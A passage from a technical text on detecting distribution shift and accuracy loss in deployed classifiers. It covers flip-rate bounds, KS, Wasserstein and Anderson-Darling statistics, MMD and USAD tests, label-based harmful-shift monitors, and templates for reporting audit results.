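An audit has a stronger check than D, and it needs no labels beyond those that established the clean accuracy. Let a be the clean accuracy and f the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. A flip can happen in three ways. Let q be the share of all inputs that go from a right prediction to a wrong one, r the share that go from wrong to right, and s the share that go from one wrong class to another. Then

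f = q + r + s

accuracy loss = q − r = f − 2r − s

The inputs counted in r and s are all ones that the classifier got wrong when they were clean, so r + s is at most 1 − a. The amount subtracted from f, 2r + s, is therefore between 0 and 2(1 − a), which gives

f − 2(1 − a) ≤ accuracy loss ≤ f

With f = 0.30 and a = 0.95, the accuracy loss is between 0.20 and 0.30. It is 0.20 only if the perturbation corrects every error the classifier made on clean inputs. Most perturbations correct few errors, so the true loss is usually closer to 0.30.

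The bound holds no matter how the confidences change. Kalita and Singh's strongest attacks raised confidence while changing 98% of the predictions at a pixel limit of 4/255. If the attacked networks were right on 90% of the clean images, accuracy fell by at least 78 points. The bound can also show that accuracy has not fallen much, which a small D cannot. A brightness change that flips 2.8% of the predictions cannot lower accuracy by more than 2.8 points.

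The interval is 2(1 − a) wide, so the check is most useful for accurate classifiers. With a clean accuracy of 0.75 and the same flip rate of 0.30, accuracy could have fallen by 30 points or risen by 20. The perturbation must preserve the labels, and a must apply to the audited inputs, which may not be true of an accuracy measured on another hospital's scans. Sampling error adds about 3 points of uncertainty either way for a flip rate of 0.30 measured on 1,000 inputs.

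A few labels can narrow the interval. The examiner needs to label only inputs whose predicted class flipped, because the rest don't contribute to the accuracy loss. Suppose 30% of inputs flipped, and in a random sample of 100 flips, the clean prediction was right for 85 and the perturbed one for 5. The estimated loss is 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.24, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from sampling the flips.

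An operator cannot compute the flip rate during monitoring, because an incoming image has no clean copy to compare predictions with. The operator could perturb the image further, but this would measure how stable the current prediction is, and a wrong prediction can be very stable.

### Other statistics on the same confidences

D is only one way to summarise the gap between the two cumulative curves. Other statistics are sensitive to different changes:

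| Statistic | Calculation | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| KS distance D | Largest gap | A difference concentrated around one confidence level |
| Mean difference | Area between the curves, with its sign | A general rise or fall |
| Wasserstein distance | Area between the curves, all counted as positive | How far confidences moved, in either direction |
| Cramér-von Mises | Average squared gap over the pooled confidences | Moderate gaps over much of the range |
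| Anderson-Darling | The same average, with more weight at both ends | Changes among the lowest and highest few per cent |

If all confidences fall from the range 0.98 to 0.99 to the range 0.96 to 0.97, D is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.02. If every confidence is 0.8 and a perturbation changes half of them to 0.6 and the other half to 1.0, the mean difference is zero, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 and D is 0.5.

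The Anderson-Darling statistic divides each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the share of the pooled confidences at or below that point. This makes it good at detecting faults that badly affect only a few inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new confidences fall below all 1,000 reference confidences, and the other 950 are distributed as before. D is then 0.05, and the p-value is 0.16 from the KS test, about 0.07 from the Cramér-von Mises test, and less than 0.01 from the Anderson-Darling test.

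Recalibrating the model with a strictly increasing function of confidence changes the mean difference and the Wasserstein distance but leaves the other three the same.

### Kernel tests on internal features

A test on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the final layer, uses more information than a test on confidence. There are often several hundred of these features per input, and they may differ clearly between daytime and night-time photographs even if the classifier gives both the same confidence, so that D is zero.

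The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs' features. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical features and nearly 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from the clean inputs and y and y′ from the new ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the new inputs are as similar to the clean ones as inputs within each group are to one another. The examiner finds the threshold by shuffling inputs between the two groups, as in a permutation test on confidences.

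Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that an MMD test is poor at detecting adversarial attacks when batches are small. It detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average position of the features, whereas attacks often change how widely the features spread and how they react to small disturbances.

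USAD adds a statistic for each of these effects. The variance discrepancy compares the spread of the features in the two groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different inputs in a group. For the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each input and compares how the features vary in response. It then uses a permutation test on a weighted combination of the two statistics to decide whether to raise the alarm.

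Zhou, Tian and colleagues report that USAD detected almost every batch of ten images attacked at a pixel limit of 4/255, on benchmarks that include CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also report that it did at least 24.8% better than earlier tests of the same type. This makes it attractive where an attack is the main concern. However, they acknowledge that harmless changes can affect the same properties of the features and set off the test. USAD therefore helps detect attacks sooner but does not show whether accuracy has fallen.

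### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

Some tests try to ignore harmless changes altogether. The approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas makes the fewest assumptions but needs true labels, which may arrive late. It calculates an upper confidence limit U for the old error rate and a lower confidence limit L for the new one, and raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

For example, if the classifier was wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled reference inputs, U might be 0.125. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm goes off once the data show the new error rate is above 0.175. L remains valid however often the operator checks it, and the guarantee against false alarms holds for any kind of shift. Such a test can detect greater harm sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for a related method, the expected delay depends inversely on the rise in average loss.

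Without labels, a test needs an assumption to connect what it measures with accuracy. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) assume covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Their method, the Detectron, trains new versions of the classifier to agree with the original on the training data but disagree on the new inputs. Disagreement should be hard to learn if the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs, so if it is easy to learn, the original classifier is probably guessing.

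To find out how much disagreement is normal, the Detectron repeats the training with unseen inputs from the old conditions, 100 times by default. The table compares the version that measures the entropy of the combined predictions with KS tests on the softmax outputs and a kernel test. It shows the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| New data | Inputs | KS tests | Kernel test | Detectron |
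|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| | 50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| | 50 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| | 50 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The Detectron was clearly the best of the three, and neither the KS tests nor the kernel test consistently beat the other. But all three changes in the data lowered accuracy, so these results do not show how often the Detectron raises an alarm over a harmless change. It also takes far more computation than a KS test, and Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it can miss harmful shifts if too many different models fit the training data.

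In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which most flagged inputs have large errors. In deployment, they track the share of flagged inputs and subtract the share of false flags measured earlier. Their guarantee against false alarms requires that false flags do not become more common. They suggest that the confidence of a well-calibrated two-class model could replace the second model. In that case, a dirty lens that lowers confidence without causing errors would make false flags more common, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

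In a test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier for each state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each classifier to the other regions and to later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 1% of the harmful shifts. They counted even a small rise in error as harmful, which probably accounts for some of the missed shifts.

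*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m. It returns "suitable" if the test rejects this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise. An ordinary KS test instead has the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so a small sample can pass simply because it contains little evidence. The filter uses twelve signals, including the top-class confidence, to estimate the probability that each prediction is right, then compares the average estimates on the old and new data with a one-sided t-test.

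This works only if the estimated probabilities are as well calibrated on the new data as on the old. If they are not, the margin needs correcting:

corrected margin = m + (overestimate of accuracy on old data) − (overestimate on new data)

If m = 0.05 and the overestimate is 0.03 on the new data only, the corrected margin is 0.02. Measuring the overestimate requires a small labelled sample from the new conditions.

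Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction and with m = 0. On satellite images from different years and regions, it never returned "suitable" in about 8,400 experiments in which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it sometimes did after smaller falls. They designed the filter for covariate shift, so these results don't show that it is reliable when class proportions change or someone manipulates the inputs.

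### What a few labels add

Labelling a small random sample of the new inputs avoids all these assumptions. If the classifier is right on about 90% of the inputs, the standard error with 200 labels is

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) = 0.021

so the sample fixes the accuracy to about 4 points either way at 95% confidence. With 50 labels the margin is about 8 points, and with 800 it is about 2. Label-free estimators can have similar average errors, but their worst errors are far larger and give no warning. The sample must be random, because labelling only the least confident predictions would make the classifier look worse than it is.

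Unlabelled inputs can make the labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to guess the missing labels and correct the guesses with the true ones:

estimated error = error on unlabelled inputs according to the guesses + (true error − error according to the guesses, both on labelled inputs)

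If the guesses imply an error rate of 8% on labelled inputs where the true rate is 10%, they are 2 percentage points too low. If they imply 12% on the unlabelled inputs, the estimate is therefore 14%. Poor guesses make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. Zhang and colleagues use it in a sequential alarm like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, without assuming anything about calibration.

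The same correction works with the classifier's own confidences. The labelled sample measures over-confidence under the new conditions, which is exactly what the confidences alone cannot provide, and

estimated accuracy = mean confidence on all new inputs − over-confidence on the labelled sample

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 80% of inputs a confidence of 0.99 and the rest 0.54. An accuracy estimate from 200 labelled inputs alone has a margin of error of 4.2 points. Adding the confidence scores from many unlabelled inputs reduces it to 3.3. This modest gain disappears if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

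An operator can also use labels to confirm a suspected change in the mix of classes. Choi describes a test for an operator who has already chosen a correction, for example because illness is known to have risen from 50% to 80% of patients. This correction gives ill patients a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and healthy ones a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For each labelled patient, the operator divides the weight of the true class by the average weight implied by the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gave a 70% probability of illness, this average is 1.24, so the resulting factor is 1.29 if the patient is ill and 0.32 if not. When the product of these factors across patients exceeds 20, the data support the correction at the 5% level, however often the operator has checked the product. The operator must fix the weights before seeing the labels, and the classifier must have been calibrated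 under the old conditions. Choi's simulations covered only regression, so the test's performance with classifiers is less certain.

### Reporting a KS result

A reader can interpret a KS result only if the report states:

- the model, its preprocessing and any calibration step
- the perturbation and its severity, or the dates of the batch and the reference sample
- the number of inputs on each side, and whether they are the same inputs or otherwise related
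- the downward and upward distances, and the confidence at which the larger one occurs
- the p-value, the test that produced it and the number of tests run
- the change in mean confidence and, in an audit, the flip rate
- the alarm level, the accuracy loss it represents and the perturbation families used to check it
- the evidence about accuracy, with its margin of error, or a statement that there is none

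For an audit, the main results might read:

> We tested 1,000 unlabelled images, each clean and with Gaussian blur (σ = 2 pixels). The downward Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.14, at a confidence of 0.99, and the upward distance was 0.01. A swap test with 999 rearrangements gave p = 0.001. Mean confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.91. Blurring changed 12% of predictions, and clean accuracy on labelled images from the same source is 0.95, so blurring lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

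A monitoring report has no flip rate, so its statement about accuracy has to come from labels:

> We compared 1,000 images from 3 March with 50,000 reference images. The downward distance was 0.11, at a confidence of 0.97, and the upward distance was 0.02. The alarm level is 0.064, set for a tolerated loss of 5 points. Mean confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Accuracy on 200 randomly chosen images was 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.89), compared with 0.92 on the reference images.
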